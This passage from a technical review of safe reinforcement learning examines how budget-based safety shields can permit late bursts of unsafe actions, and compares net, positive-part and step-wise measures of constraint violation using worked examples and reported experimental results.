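Under the shield's basic rule, the allowance can never fall as long as the cost predictions are right, because spending the full allowance leaves the same amount for each remaining step and spending less leaves more. Tomashevskiy describes the shield as becoming stricter as the agent uses up its budget, but any such tightening has to come from a second part of the shield, which multiplies the allowance by a factor between 0 and 1. The factor is lower when traffic is dense or changing quickly, so it can block a burst in heavy traffic but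 may barely limit one in light traffic.

The basic rule can even create a burst when costs are all or nothing. Suppose that each unsafe step costs 1 and the budget is 20 for 1,000 steps. The allowance starts at 0.02, so the shield blocks every unsafe action at first. The allowance reaches 1 when 20 steps remain, and the agent may then act unsafely in all of them. This problem is less severe with Tomashevskiy's costs, which depend on the distance to other vehicles and can take intermediate values.

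Spending never exceeds the total budget in either example, because the allowance is never larger than the amount left. Tomashevskiy's own guarantee is that total cost stays within the sum of all the allowances, which is useful only if that sum is within the budget. In the example with eight idle steps, the allowances add up to about 24, more than twice the budget.

A fixed ceiling on each step's allowance is a simple way to prevent the late burst. If the allowance could never exceed 1.5, the idle agent could spend only 3 units in the last two steps and would leave 7 unused. Leaving them unused is sensible if spending a lot in one step could cause serious harm, but wasteful if only the total matters.

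Tomashevskiy tested the full shield on four simulated driving tasks, each with four levels of variation in traffic. The average collision rate fell from 0.0822 without the shield to 0.0069 with it, using the same policy, which had been trained without any safety constraint. The result shows that filtering actions can prevent many collisions, but not that an allowance based on the budget works better than a fixed threshold or training under a cost limit. The benefit was smaller on the merging task with the most variable traffic, where the rate fell from 0.0254 to 0.0198. The tests measured collisions and distances between vehicles, so they do not show whether the agent saved its budget for a burst.

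### Net and positive-part violation

The way researchers count violations also determines whether an algorithm can offset bursts with safe periods. Let cₖ be the cost in episode k and b the limit. Net violation is the sum of cₖ − b over all episodes, so an episode below the limit cancels one above it. Positive-part violation adds up only the excesses:

Σ max(cₖ − b, 0).

Wei, Liu and Ying (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, give an example in which the cost alternates between 1 below and 1 above the limit. After 100 episodes, the net violation is zero, even though half the episodes broke the limit. The positive-part violation, which adds up only the amounts above the limit, is 50. Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*, point out that under this stricter measure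 an algorithm can't make up for large early violations by being very cautious later.

To control the stricter measure, researchers have to change how the algorithm sets the penalty on cost. Under the usual updates, a run of safe episodes lowers the penalty on later spending. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) changes the update so that it accumulates only the estimated excesses. Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026), in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, calculate a new penalty in every round from the current cost estimates, so past slack has no effect. The penalty is zero if the predicted cost is within the limit, and otherwise just high enough to bring that cost down to the limit, up to a fixed maximum.

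Pandit and colleagues tested this method on choosing controllers for a simulated drone and thermostat schedules for a simulated building. Its positive-part violation was 6 to 9 times lower than that of two methods that carry slack forward. In the drone test, its total shortfall from the best policy within the limit was also smaller, at 57 compared with 94 and 88. That total leaves out rounds in which a method beat the best policy by exceeding the limit, so it does not show which method performed best overall. Carrying slack forward explains only part of the difference in violation. In the drone test, more than half of the other methods' violation came from roughly the first 10,000 episodes, when their penalty weights, which started at zero, were still settling.

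Positive-part violation can still miss a burst within an episode. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023) therefore count the excess at every step in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*. Suppose two episodes have two steps each, with a limit of 1 per step and 2 per episode. The costs are 3 and 0 in the first episode and 0 and 1 in the second. The total excess is 1 when counted by episode and 2 when counted by step.

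| Measure | Calculation | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Net, by episode | (3 − 2) + (1 − 2) | 0 |
| Positive part, by episode | 1 + 0 | 1 |
| Positive part, by step | 2 + 0 + 0 + 0 | 2 |

Stradi, Pandit and their colleagues also measure violations using a policy's expected cost, so low-cost runs can still offset high-cost runs of the same policy. The earlier plan that spends 100 in one episode in 100 and nothing in the others has an expected cost of 1, equal to its budget, so its positive-part violation is zero. Pandit and colleagues offer a stricter version that applies the limit separately to each situation the agent observes before acting. This version would rule out the plan if the agent could recognise the rare episode in advance, but it requires every situation to have an option with an expected cost below the limit.
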